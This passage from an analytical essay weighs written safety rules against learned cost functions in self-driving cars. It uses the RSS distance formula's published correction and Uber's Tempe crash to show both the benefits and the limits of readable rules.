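Both crashes support the relocation claim, since engineers had written the rules that caused the damage. Defenders of rule layers can reply that this is still progress. People can read a written rule, prove properties of it, test it and correct it for a whole fleet, which is much harder with a learned cost function.

The history of the RSS formula supports this reply. Because Mobileye published the formula, Koopman and colleagues could find and correct the flaw described earlier, which matters when the rear car has the better brakes. In the earlier example (30 m/s and 8 m/s² for the rear car, 20 m/s and 2 m/s² for the front one), the original formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The corrected one adds up how much the rear car gains on the front car until their speeds are equal. With the same response time of 1 s and acceleration of 2 m/s²,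 the rear car gains 12 m while responding and 14²/(2 × 6) = 16.3 m afterwards, so the minimum gap is 28.3 m. A reader can check this calculation but could not find a comparable mistake by reading the 88,700 parameters of DriveIRL's network.

Formal tools, such as the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch applied to RSS, make such checks more systematic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a program that determines whether a controller has a given obligation, and tried it on a published design for a self-driving car.

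Investigators could also identify the rules involved in the Tempe crash and when each one applied. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was the company's own test, on a crash it had already studied, and the software contained other changes. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the suppression may still have served a purpose at 45 mph, the speed of the Tempe tests.

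However, a readable rule helps only if somebody examines it critically. Uber knew about its suppression rule before the crash and kept it. Outside experts had little chance to object, because the United States had no required safety standards for automated driving systems and safety self-assessments were voluntary. Rules also become harder to check as their number grows. A rulebook with 200 rules has 19,900 pairs that could conflict, and a designer can't foresee every scene that would cause a conflict.

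The strength of the argument also depends on what a rule refers to. The RSS distance uses a few physical quantities that engineers can measure and test. Terms such as "bicycle" and "side impact" depend on classifications by perception software, which often relies on neural networks. An engineer can understand every word of a rule about pedestrians and still not know what the car will classify as a pedestrian. For these rules, some of the error still comes from a component that is as hard to inspect as the learned cost function.

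A faulty rule operates in every car until it is corrected, though a software update can correct it in all of them at once. When one of Uber's Volvo test cars crashed in Tempe, all the others were running the same software.
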